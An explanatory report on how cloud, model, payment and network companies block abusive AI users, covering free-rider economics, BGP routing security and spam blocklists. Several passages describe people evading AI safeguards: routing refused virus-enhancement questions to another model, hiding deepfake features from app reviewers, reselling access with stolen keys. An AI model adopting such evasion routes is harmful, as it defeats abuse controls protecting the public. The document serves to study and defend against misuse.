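# Voluntary and mandated blocking of abusive AI users by cloud, API and compute companies

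## Blocking by intermediaries and the free-rider problem

People who use AI systems for fraud, hacking or sexual deepfakes rarely own everything they need. They rent servers or buy access to another company's model, collect money through a card network, and rely on hosting and domain companies to keep their websites online. Each of these companies is an intermediary, a company whose service an abuser must use, and any of them can turn a customer away. Blocking is voluntary when an intermediary refuses or cuts off customers or traffic without a legal duty to do so. A mandate is a legal duty to block, screen or obtain a licence, with a penalty for failing to comply.

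The question of whether companies will block reliably without a mandate, and what a mandate adds, is older than AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people such as a fraudulent client's accountants and lawyers liable for misconduct they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. The issue arose again with the internet and the telephone network, where network operators can filter false routing information, mail operators can refuse mail from known spammers, and telephone companies can stop illegal calls. In each industry, some companies blocked early and others held out.

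### What each company can see and cut off

Compute providers, which rent out servers or AI chips, are at the base of the AI supply chain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes what they can learn about a customer without opening the customer's files. From billing details and measurements of how their machines run, they can probably tell whether a large job is training a new model or running a finished one for users, and they can estimate how much computation it has used. They cannot tell a fraud chatbot from a customer-service chatbot, because they don't see the customer's code or data. They can easily close an account, and routinely do, but they would need to look at the code or data to switch off one harmful model inside it. The paper focuses on very large AI developers, and someone who rents a few chips for a scam leaves even fewer signs. One partial remedy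 is a know-your-customer check, in which a company verifies who a customer is before or during service, as banks do to catch money laundering.

A model provider runs an AI model and sells access to it, often through an API (an interface for other programs). Every request passes through its systems, so it can usually read what a compute provider cannot. It also has more precise ways to respond, such as refusing a single request, closing the account, or asking for proof of identity. But an abusive request may look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, Anthropic's model, played most of the people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model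 read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic, no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Some business customers also buy a service under which the provider keeps no record of their content, which leaves little to examine afterwards.

A reseller passes its own customers' requests to another company's model or servers, so the model provider sees one account that many people may be using. Anthropic found one such relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The reseller knows who its customers are and could drop one of them, but it would lose the revenue, and some resellers exist to sell access to people whom the model provider would refuse. The model provider can close the reseller's account, but that cuts off all of the reseller's customers,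 including any honest ones.

Payment companies see a merchant and its transactions but not images or prompts. They can, however, stop the merchant from taking money. In August 2025, 47 US state and territory attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others about sexual deepfakes, according to *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), a notice from their national association, NAAG. In the letter (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2025), they complained that sellers of deepfake tools displayed the payment companies' logos on their pages. They wanted the companies to look for such sellers under their existing terms of service instead of waiting for reports.

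A similar gap between terms and practice appears among network services, meaning web hosts, domain registrars, certificate issuers and email companies. These firms know a customer's domain name and account, and they can withdraw the service that keeps a site reachable. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites that hosted AI-generated sexual imagery of people who had not consented, and 38 of those existed for that purpose, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reported that Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail were the dominant suppliers. Such companies' terms often prohibit harmful content, yet the sites were online.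 Google answered that it could not investigate without the specific domains. That is partly fair, but the researchers had found the sites using only keyword searches and Google Alerts, and had identified each site's suppliers with open-source tools.

App stores can inspect a product before anyone downloads it, but developers can hide abusive features from reviewers. Apple removed 19 apps that had concealed deepfake tools behind ordinary features to get past its reviewers, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). Similarly, part of the dating-app studio's software switched on only while a store was reviewing the app.

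Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no model provider can cut off an abusive user. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers generally cannot reverse such a release, even if they later discover a danger, and that people with the model files can get around the built-in safeguards. Compute, payment and network companies may still be able to block the abuser, but a compute provider cannot do so if the abuser owns the hardware.

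### Four legal settings

Under the strictest rules, the law forbids a company to block its customers, and it must carry whatever they send. American telephone companies worked under rules close to this for years because they had a duty to complete callers' calls, but they can now block far more calls.

A permissive rule allows intermediaries to block but does not require it. Most bans by AI model providers happen under such a rule. The company decides whom to drop and bears the risk of wrongful blocks, which cut off legitimate users or calls. At scale some wrongful blocks are certain. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. Successful appeals were about one in ten of all appeals and less than 0.4 per cent of bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because many people who lose an account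 never appeal, and many banned accounts were throwaways whose owners had no grounds to appeal.

A safe harbour protects an intermediary from liability when it blocks a customer wrongly but in good faith. Blocking stays optional. A customer who loses service by mistake suffers the same loss as before, but can no longer win damages for it, or can do so only by proving bad faith.

The last setting is a government mandate. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). One company can be in several of these settings at once. A cloud company may be required to refuse one customer, free to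 refuse another, and bound to a third by a contract it cannot simply end.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose five model providers each have abusive customers. Each provider can block its own at a cost of 3 in staff, software and lost sales, which prevents harm worth 5. The benefit is spread evenly over all five, say because a scandal at one provider damages trust in the whole industry and brings stricter laws for everyone. So a provider that blocks spends 3 and gets back 1.

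Suppose each of five providers can block abusive users at a cost of 3, and each one that blocks produces a benefit of 1 for every provider, including itself. A provider that blocks is 2 worse off than if it had not, whatever the other four do, so none of them blocks. If all five blocked, each would receive 5 at a cost of 3, a gain of 2. A free rider is a company that gains from others' blocking while saving the cost of blocking or keeping the revenue it would lose by blocking. If four providers block and the fifth does not, the fifth gains 4 and the others gain 1 each. If the fifth also blocked, its gain would fall from 4 to 2.

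A provider will block if the penalty for not blocking is larger than 2. With a fine of 2.5, for example, it loses 2 by blocking and 2.5 by refusing. A private benefit above 2 has the same effect without a law. Business customers may pay more for a supplier with a clean record. Anthropic also reports that services reselling Claude to unauthorised users often pay with fake or stolen cards, or run on login keys stolen from paying companies. A provider that stops them avoids unpaid bills and angry clients. If these savings are worth 2.5, it gets back 3.5 for the 3 it spends on blocking.

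A safe harbour instead lowers the cost of blocking. If half of the 3 is the expected bill for lawsuits and settlements over wrongful blocks, protection from liability reduces the cost to 1.5, which is still more than the 1 that the provider gets back. The provider blocks only if its cost falls below 1 or it has some private benefit that makes up the difference. A safe harbour can therefore persuade a company that was already close to blocking, but it won't change the decision of one that earns good money from abusers.

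Economists treat the prevented harm as a public good, a benefit that reaches people whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that such goods differ in how individual contributions combine. Ordinarily they add up, a case Varian called total effort when he applied the idea to computer systems two decades later in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He found that the party with the most to gain relative to its cost makes all the effort, the others free-ride, and the total is too small. If one provider in the five-provider example instead bears 4 of every 5 units of harm, blocking saves it 4 units at a cost of 3. It then blocks without outside pressure, and the small providers do nothing. Blocking by a few market leaders is therefore weak evidence that the rest will follow.

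Varian proposes fining whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to the loss that a failure imposes on the others. In the example with equal shares, the fine would be 4, since each provider's refusal to block causes a loss of 1 to each of the other four. Any fine above 2 would be enough to make a provider block, because blocking here is a yes-or-no choice, but a fine of 4 makes the provider take the whole harm of 5 into account.

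In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reached a related result for AI supply chains in which one model provider sells to several competing firms. The provider may spend too little on safety because the firms keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises the spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's analysis covers accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. The problem is worse for abuse, because abusive customers pay for a less safe model, whereas the travel agency would pay something for a safer one.

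### When abusers move

Contrary to the assumption so far, one company's blocking often does no good by itself, because abusers move to intermediaries that do not block them. This is called displacement. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

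The example allows for this if we change one assumption, so that harm falls only when all five providers block, and then by 5 for each of them. If four block, the abusers move to the fifth, and the four have spent 12 between them without reducing the harm. The table shows what each provider ends up with after costs, depending on how many of the other four block.

| Others that block | Each block helps: provider blocks | Each block helps: provider does not | Abusers move: provider blocks | Abusers move: provider does not |
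|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Two outcomes are now stable. If all five block, a provider that stops goes from 2 to 0, so nobody stops. If nobody blocks, a provider that starts goes from 0 to −3, so nobody starts. Which outcome the providers reach depends on what they expect of each other. A provider that cannot see the others' choices should block only if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all four will block, since 60 per cent of the benefit of 5 equals the cost of 3. If it treats their choices as independent, it must think each is about 88 per cent likely to block. With twenty providers and the same costs and benefits, that figure is about 97 per cent.

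Hirshleifer called this kind of good weakest-link, because the total equals the smallest contribution. He was fairly optimistic, concluding that people fall short of the ideal by less under this rule than when contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory on players who contributed in turn, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their results confirmed it. Anyone who contributes less than everyone else lowers the total for themselves too, so they cannot free-ride on the others.

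The order of play matters, though. Suppose the five providers decide one after another, and each can see the earlier decisions. If the first four block, the last gains 2 by blocking, so it blocks too. The fourth foresees this and also blocks, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier provider. Varian proved the general result for two parties, showing that only the best of the stable outcomes remains when they move in turn. Providers of AI models mostly cannot observe each other this way. A company can announce a policy against abuse, but its competitors cannot easily check how strictly it enforces the policy.

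The favorable result also requires every provider to want the blocking to succeed. If one of the five earns 3 from the abusers who come to it and would gain only 2 by joining the others, it stays out. The harm then continues however much the other four spend, and once they understand this they will stop spending. Any income from abuse above 2 produces this result. In Varian's version, the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and when costs differ between parties, reliability falls as their number grows. This is the strongest theoretical case for a mandate, but the fine needed depends on what the holdout expects the others to do. If it expects them to block, a fine above 1 is enough. If it expects them not to, the fine has to exceed 6, which is the 3 it would spend on blocking plus the 3 in income it would give up. A provider with no income from abuse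 needs a fine above 3 to block alone, compared with 2 in the version without displacement.

The form of liability also matters. Varian showed that making one party pay for every failure, whatever care it took, does not work in general for weakest-link goods, because they need effort from both parties and the one that receives compensation loses its reason to make an effort. A standard of due care does work, with liability only for those who fall below it. Varian added that the standard gives everyone a common point to aim at. For AI companies, the standard might be a rule that names the identity checks a provider must carry out. Such a rule could help even if regulators seldom fined anyone, since each provider would have a better idea of what the others were doing.

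Regulators cannot fine companies outside their jurisdiction for refusing to block abusive users. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work would move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopted the same scheme.

Real abuse falls somewhere between the two versions of the example. Switching providers takes time, and the provider that does not block may have a worse model. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who worked on bird flu with Claude in 2026, using only the company's weakest class of models because its safeguards robustly blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. This is the company's estimate of its own product, but it suggests that blocking can reduce harm even when it fails to stop the abuser.

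### Four questions for any industry

Which version comes closest depends on three facts that vary by industry. The first is who benefits from blocking. A mail operator that stops spam helps its own users the same day, while a network operator that filters false routes mostly protects people outside its network. The second is who can see whether a company blocks. Companies that can observe each other may keep to a common standard without fines, and a regulator can't fine violations it can't detect. The third is what companies gain by not blocking. If they only save a little effort, persuasion may be enough, but a company that depends on abusive customers for its revenue won't drop them because its competitors ask.

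The legal rule affects who bears the losses from wrongful blocks. Under a permissive rule, the company bears some of them through lawsuits and lost sales, so it has some reason to be careful. A safe harbour shifts more of the losses onto the customer who lost the account or the phone line. A mandate that punishes only the abuse a company fails to block also shifts losses onto customers, because the cheapest way to avoid the fine is to block too much.

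## Routing-security norms among network operators

Network operators faced the choice between blocking and free riding long before AI companies did. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks run by telephone companies, universities, cloud companies and others. Each network holds blocks of addresses and announces them to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcements on until routers around the world have a path to each address. The protocol for these announcements, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), has no built-in check that an announcement is true, so networks mostly trust what their neighbours announce.

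On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom accidentally disrupted YouTube worldwide while trying to block it inside Pakistan. It falsely announced a route to a small block of YouTube's addresses. Routers choose the most specific route they know, so they preferred this one to the true route for the larger block around it. PCCW Global, the upstream provider that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the Internet, accepted the false route and passed it on. For about two hours, YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). As the intermediary, PCCW Global could have stopped this, but the harm fell mostly on YouTube and its users.

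Other false routes are deliberate. In February 2022 hackers used one to steal about $1.9 million from the cryptocurrency platform KLAYswap, according to a review of that year by MANRS (2023), an industry programme for routing security. In October 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster reported that attackers abroad had forged routing and address data and sent Internet users in several provinces to gambling sites (CGTN, *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites*, 2026).

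### Signed records and the origin check

The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. Five regional registries hand out Internet addresses, and since 2011 they have issued certificates to the holders. A holder can use its certificate to publish a signed record that names the network allowed to announce a block of addresses and the smallest piece of the block that the network may announce separately. Other networks download these records, verify the signatures and check each incoming announcement against them. A route is valid if it matches a record, and invalid if a record covers the addresses but names a different network or allows only larger blocks. If no record covers the addresses, the route is "not found", and networks let it through because dropping it would cut off everyone who has not signed.

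Engineers call this check origin validation. If it had existed in 2008, YouTube could have signed its addresses and PCCW Global's routers could have dropped the Pakistani route automatically. The network doing the blocking doesn't need to judge who is honest, because the holder of the addresses has written the rule. So a holder can also cut itself off by mistake, as North Korea did when an error in the record for its four address blocks took the country's whole small network offline, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

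Operators also use the Internet Routing Registry, an older set of databases dating from 1995. Its entries carry no cryptographic proof, and many are out of date.

Origin validation checks only the network at the start of a path, so it cannot catch a forged path that keeps the correct origin. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes an attack in which two networks first announced 13 small blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. From 19 July they left the true origin in place and forged the path behind it, so that one of them appeared to be a provider to the real carrier. In one snapshot, 1,294 China Mobile blocks had such paths. A newer kind of signed record lists a network's upstream providers, which would expose an invented one. The record works only if the operator lists every provider, as a speaker from the European registry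 explained at a 2026 meeting (MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026)).

### What MANRS asks of its members

A small group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014 with support from the non-profit Internet Society. MANRS now has separate programmes for network operators, Internet exchange points, content and cloud companies, and equipment makers.

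A network operator that joins must check the routes its customers announce, keep its contact details current, and register its own routes, at least 90 per cent of which must match an entry in RPKI or the older databases. RPKI is only recommended, so a member can meet the requirement without signing anything. Blocking outgoing traffic with forged source addresses is also only recommended for operators, but content and cloud companies must do it and must register all their routes.

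MANRS audits applicants. An elected steering committee supervises the audits, hears appeals and can recommend suspending a member that falls below the minimum requirements. However, each company decides which of its networks to enrol, and many large companies run several. In *Mind Your MANRS* (2022), Du, Testart and colleagues found that 70 per cent of member organisations had enrolled all their networks. Another 117 organisations announced some of their addresses from networks they had not enrolled, and eight of those announced all their addresses that way. A company like these eight can advertise its membership while its routing stays outside the programme.

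Since early 2022 MANRS has sent every member a monthly report on its own conformance. The public sees regional and global totals, but the Internet Society declined to publish which members fail. Outsiders can still check much of a member's conformance themselves, because RIPE NCC, the European registry, and the RouteViews project publish BGP announcements collected from hundreds of routers.

### Whether members keep the norms

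Du and colleagues used these public records to look up which routes each network had announced and passed on. They compared members, as listed on 1 May 2022, with non-members that had similar numbers of customers. Of the 849 member operator networks, 810 met the 90 per cent registration threshold, and 18 of the 21 member content and cloud networks met the stricter one. Members had signed 58.2 per cent of their address space in RPKI, against 30.2 per cent for everyone else.

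For the duty to check customers' routes, they reported that 83 per cent of members complied fully, passing on no customer route that conflicted with the databases. That figure is high partly because it counts 359 networks that passed on no customer routes at all. Of the other 435 networks, 301 complied, about 69 per cent, and none of the 24 largest did. Those 24 handle so many routes that full compliance may be unrealistic. For the median network among them, about 2.5 per cent of routes were bad.

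Large members did somewhat better than large non-members at stopping routes that RPKI marks as invalid. Eleven of 24 large members passed on none, against 31 of 86 large non-members. The worst large member had 1.1 per cent invalid routes and the worst large non-member had 6.4 per cent. Medium-sized members and non-members barely differed, with 91.3 per cent of members and 92.4 per cent of non-members passing on no invalid routes.

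None of this proves that joining MANRS changed anyone's behaviour, because careful operators may be the ones that join. Much of the rise in members' signed addresses after 2020 came when MANRS opened its content and cloud programme, which brought in Amazon and Cloudflare. The best evidence for an effect comes from China Telecom, which was involved in several large routing leaks between 2010 and 2019 and joined MANRS in late 2020. Kentik knows of no major leak by a Chinese carrier since. But China Telecom's main network still had only four signed entries in RPKI in April 2026.

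The researchers also told six large members about their bad routes. Of the five that replied, two had found and fixed the cause and three were investigating. Three of the five said they read the monthly reports but needed more actionable information, and the contacts at the other two did not know the reports existed. Specific complaints from outside seem to have prompted more action than the monthly reports.

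### Three practices and who gains from them

The norms cover practices that benefit operators to different degrees. An operator that signs its addresses protects itself, because others can then reject false claims to them. One that drops invalid routes protects itself and its customers from having their traffic misdirected. One that blocks forged source addresses in outgoing traffic protects only other networks. By the reasoning in the free-rider example, signing should be the most common of the three practices and blocking forged addresses the least common.

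Signing has spread quickly. In April 2022, 33 per cent of the announced IPv4 address space, the older and still dominant kind, had a signed record. In September 2026, IPinfo measured 65.0 per cent. Counted by routes, the share rose from 54.0 to 70.3 per cent in one year. Most of the acceleration came from China, where the share of signed addresses rose from 3.7 to 83.0 per cent. Elsewhere the share rose by about five points, roughly the same as the year before.

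The national registry, CNNIC, drove the Chinese jump, rather than individual operators. It published records for the big carriers, and one record grew from 69 entries in April to 19,975 in July. CNNIC had prepared for this during 2025 with a forum, a deployment guide and training for at least 400 people (Yu (2026), in *CNNIC Update*). It is unclear whether the government ordered the carriers to take part. The forgers in the 2026 campaign switched from false origins to false paths in July, when most of the signing was done. That fits displacement, but the timing could be a coincidence.

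Indonesia's registry got a similar result with less central control. It built an easy-to-use signing tool, awarded badges and emailed members whose routes were unsigned. Coverage there rose from just over 60 per cent to 90.6 per cent by late 2025, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026), a survey by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry.

Far fewer operators drop invalid routes than sign their own. MANRS counted 886 participants at the end of 2022. Over 66 per cent had valid signed records, but only 11 per cent were using origin validation. MANRS compared the 66 per cent with 34 per cent globally, though its own global count had reached 42 per cent by that December. Members must check only their customers' routes and may use the older databases to do so, which helps explain the low use of origin validation. By February 2026 origin validation worked at 26.6 per cent of APNIC's measurement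 points worldwide. The figure was 61.3 per cent in the North American registry's region, 35.3 per cent in the European one and 13.2 per cent in the Asia-Pacific.

APNIC's explanation is that signing is low-risk and the tools are good, while filtering can go wrong. Operators fear dropping traffic their customers want, and many have old, incompatible systems. The fear has some basis, since many invalid routes come from mistakes by the rightful holders. In the six organisations that Du and colleagues studied closely, more than half of the mismatches involved a sister network or a customer of the same company. An Indonesian provider had apparently signed a record barring all networks from announcing two address blocks that the provider had been using for years. An operator that drops such a route loses a working connection, and its customers will probably complain to it first.

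#### Forged source addresses

Every data packet carries its sender's address, which the sender can falsify. Attackers exploit this by sending small requests to many servers with a victim's address as the sender, so that the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. A network can stop its own users from doing this by discarding outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong to it. This saves the network little bandwidth, and the victims are usually on other networks. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025), a study of such attacks, distinguishes this outbound filtering from inbound filtering, which protects the network that does it by keeping forged packets out.

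The Spoofer project, which the research centre CAIDA now runs, has measured since 2005 whether networks block outgoing packets with forged source addresses, using software that volunteers install. In 2013 its researchers estimated that about 25 per cent of networks let such packets out (Internet Society, 2013). Luckie and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), found that at least a quarter of tested networks still did. They also found no evidence that members of MANRS, which recommends this filtering, were more likely to do it than non-members. This suggests that the recommendation achieved little.

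Reminders have not worked much better. In a randomised trial, Lone and colleagues notified operators through different channels and with different appeals (*Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, 2022). No version led to significantly more filtering than in a control group that received no notification.

CAIDA also posts the names of offending networks to operators' mailing lists every month. Its North American list for September 2025 showed no repairs, and a network called ACS-INTERNET, which CAIDA had first caught in 2016, was still letting forged packets out (CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025)). Six months later the list showed six repairs, including ACS-INTERNET's, which had taken more than nine years (CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026)). It is impossible to tell whether the public naming had anything to do with that repair.

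| Practice | Who gains | MANRS rule for network operators | Earlier adoption | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing one's own addresses | The signer | Register in RPKI or an older database | 33% of IPv4 address space (2022) | 65% of IPv4 address space |
| Dropping invalid routes | The network and its customers | Required for customers' routes only | 11% of MANRS participants (2022) | 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points |
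| Blocking forged source addresses | Strangers | Recommended | About 75% of networks (2013), at most 75% of those tested (2019) | 598 blocked, 34 open, 25 partly open in one CAIDA tally |

The units differ, and CAIDA's volunteers are not a random sample, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by measurement differences. Signing routes is more common than dropping invalid ones, as expected. Blocking forged addresses, which should be the least common, is apparently more common than dropping invalid routes. Luckie and colleagues found that at least two-thirds of tested networks did not discard incoming packets that falsely claimed to come from inside the network, although that filter protects the network itself and more networks had the outbound filter.

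Differences in effort and risk probably explain much of this. A broadband company knows which addresses it has given its customers, so checking outgoing packets is fairly simple and rarely blocks legitimate traffic. Many home routers also rewrite the sender's address, which removes most forgeries as a side effect. Origin validation, by contrast, requires new software and risks losing traffic.

The free-rider problem appears instead among the last holdouts. Three-quarters of networks blocked forged addresses in 2013, and the share had not clearly risen by 2019. An attacker needs only a few networks that don't block them. *Martians Among Us* (2025), which examined 84 sets of measurements, found a growing number of networks carrying packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public Internet. The two practices can also diverge within one country. Egypt's share of signed addresses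 rose from 23 to 99 per cent in a year, but 32 of the 136 address blocks that volunteers tested at Telecom Egypt still let forged packets out, according to CAIDA.

### Filtering by large transit networks

Networks that mainly carry traffic for other networks have much more influence on routing security. If all of a small network's upstream providers drop invalid routes, those routes never reach it, and it gets protection it neither built nor paid for directly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of BGP Origin Validation Mechanisms Using Public Data Sources* (2025), Du started from a dataset of 30,340 networks, of which 3,623 had full protection. Only 789 of those had customers or peers of their own, and Du took these to be the ones that filtered routes themselves. They included 16 of the 19 networks at the top of the Internet, which don't buy connections from any other network. The other 2,834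 probably get most of their protection from their providers.

A small network in this position has little reason to start filtering, and its free riding does little harm because it hardly passes on anyone else's routes. In the 2022 study, about 99 per cent of small networks passed on no invalid routes, whether or not they belonged to MANRS. A small network has more reason to sign as large carriers start filtering, because a signed record has no effect until somebody drops the routes that conflict with it. This would explain why signing has run so far ahead of filtering. It also means that a country's filtering rate can jump when a few carriers switch on the check, as APNIC observed.

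How much protection this gives is disputed. IPinfo found that about 596 of the routers feeding the public collections see a typical valid route, but only two see a typical invalid one. When the wrong network announces the addresses, the route reaches only one of these routers in 71 per cent of cases. Du's simulation suggests much less protection. It assumed that every address block had a signed record, let each non-filtering network announce a false route for a small block, and counted the networks that would receive it. The median network's false route reached 62,255 networks, most of the Internet.

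Part of the difference comes from what each measured. IPinfo counted actual invalid routes, many of which are operators' stray announcements of their own addresses. Du modelled the worst case, a more specific route that wins wherever it arrives. The model matched 494 of the 1,088 real paths of invalid routes that Du compared it with, and 363 of the mismatches ran through networks it had wrongly treated as filtering, so it was too optimistic about filtering. The public collections cover only part of the Internet, and a route can reach many small networks without appearing in them. Kentik's finding that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet falls in between. Current filtering seems to contain most ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who chooses connections carefully could still get far.

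In the simulation, one small network had ten upstream providers, five of which did not filter, and its false routes could reach all ten of the largest carriers within two steps. Thirteen of the 20 most harmful networks belonged to one large content company that bought connections from 14 of the top 20 carriers. A few well-connected networks that do not filter can therefore undo much of the others' filtering, although each additional carrier that filters still reduces how far a false route can spread.

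### Pressure short of a general mandate

MANRS has tried to get customers to supply the missing incentive. In 2022 it set up a working group, co-chaired by a Visa employee, to design a higher tier called MANRS+ with stricter requirements and audits. MANRS+ is meant to be a quality mark that large customers look for when choosing a provider, which would give providers the private benefit that the free-rider example lacks. This should work best for dropping invalid routes, since customers gain from it directly. A bank has no such reason to care whether its provider blocks forged addresses, so the mark would encourage that only if it required all the practices together.

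Governments have also added some pressure. The European Union adopted five MANRS measures, including the blocking of forged addresses, as key Internet standards, and committed to twice-yearly updates of a public dashboard showing each member country's readiness. The dashboard compares countries, so an individual operator that does nothing can go unnoticed. In the United States, the White House and the standards agency NIST have published recommended practices.

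The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, considered regulating routing security and opened an inquiry in 2022. It received comments from 45 organisations and individuals. Nearly 70 per cent of the responses mentioned MANRS, the industry's voluntary programme, and Microsoft advised the FCC to support the industry's guidelines and work with the programme.

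In June 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed requiring broadband providers to write confidential plans describing their past and planned work on BGP's weaknesses. The largest providers would file their plans with the agency, along with quarterly progress data. Smaller ones would only have to show theirs on request, as Security Boulevard's *FCC Pushes Ahead with Internet Routing Security Requirements* (2024) reported. The proposal focused on reporting and used signed records as the main measure of progress. It didn't set a general duty to drop invalid routes, so it was considerably weaker than the FCC's call-blocking requirements for telephone companies.

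Two non-profits, the Internet Society and the Global Cyber Alliance, had objected that April, when the FCC first suggested it could set security rules for BGP. Internet Governance Project's *The U.S. FCC's Intrusion into Routing Security* (2024) pointed out that the agency had described the problem as a national security threat, then proposed to answer it with paperwork for American providers. Du's simulation gives the critics some support. With only the current networks filtering, the median offender could reach 9,617 American networks. When the 16 networks of the major providers named by the FCC also filtered, it could still reach 9,561. However, the simulation assumed that every address block already had a signed record, so it could not measure the possible benefit of the reports pushing providers to sign more.

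The FCC based the proposal mainly on its 2024 ruling that broadband is a telecommunications service and therefore within its powers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024)). A federal appeals court struck down that ruling in January 2025. Under new leadership, the FCC (2025) also rescinded a separate ruling on carriers' cybersecurity duties and withdrew the rules it had proposed alongside it, saying that providers had strengthened their security after months of talks. The agency does not appear to have formally withdrawn the routing proposal, but it had adopted no final rule by December 2026, so American operators can still choose whether to filter.

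## Spam blocklists among mail operators

Mail operators had a more direct reason to block junk mail than network operators had to block false routes, because junk mail landed on their own servers and annoyed their own customers. In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of Internet addresses that had sent them spam or behaved badly in other ways. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), word of the list spread quickly, and the two began distributing it to anyone who wanted to block the same addresses. It became known as the Real-time Blackhole List, and they founded a company, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), to run it.

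At first subscribers received the list through BGP, the protocol routers use to exchange routes, and their routers discarded all traffic from listed addresses. Eric Ziegast, who worked for Vixie, thought that refusing only the mail would be enough. In October 1997 he turned the list into entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to find the numeric address behind a name. A mail server then needed only four lines of instructions to consult the list, as Vixie recalled in *History Question* (2008). The DNS version soon became more popular than the BGP one, and other people started their own lists. The Spamhaus Project, a British non-profit founded in 1998, runs the best-known list today.

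### Looking up a sender

A blocklist uses DNS to answer a yes-or-no question about an address. Levine gives the example of a sender at 192.0.2.99:

1. The sending computer connects to the receiving mail server, which sees the address 192.0.2.99.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers to get 99.2.0.192 and adds the blocklist's own domain name at the end.
3. It looks up the resulting name in DNS, just as a browser looks up a website.
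4. If the address is on the list, the lookup returns a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2. A second entry often gives the reason for the listing.
5. The receiving server refuses the mail and can send the reason back. If the lookup finds nothing, the server tries the next list it uses, and accepts the connection if none of them has an entry.

The numbers in the IP address are reversed because DNS names put the most general part last. The server keeps recent answers for a while, so it doesn't need a new lookup for every message from the same address.

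Some operators treat a listing as one piece of evidence among several and judge each message by its total score. A legitimate sender whose mail is refused outright finds out at once, often with a reason, while one whose mail goes to a spam folder may never know. Either way, as Levine warned, the operator lets whoever manages the list partly run its server.

### Why operators used the lists without a mandate

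A mail operator benefits on balance from using a blocklist, whether or not other operators use one. For example, Clayton (2009) reports in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that in the autumn of 2008, a British Internet provider with about 150,000 customers used quick checks, including a Spamhaus list, to reject between 32 and 56 per cent of its spam before its content filter had to examine it.

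In 2001 a participant on the North American network operators' mailing list wrote that MAPS had begun because competent operators wanted to protect themselves from careless ones. Vixie (2001) replied, correcting the history of one MAPS list and adding that they were on the same side. Adoption was fast for a voluntary scheme. Chief Marketer's *so whats maps really all about* reported that around 40 per cent of Internet users had providers that used the list, when MAPS had about 20 paid staff.

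An operator that ignores the lists when receiving mail does little damage to others, because the extra spam mostly reaches its own users. The lists also affect the sending side, where the free-rider problem is more serious. A hosting company that tolerates spammers normally suffers none of the harm they cause elsewhere. Once its addresses are listed, its other customers' mail bounces and they complain to the company.

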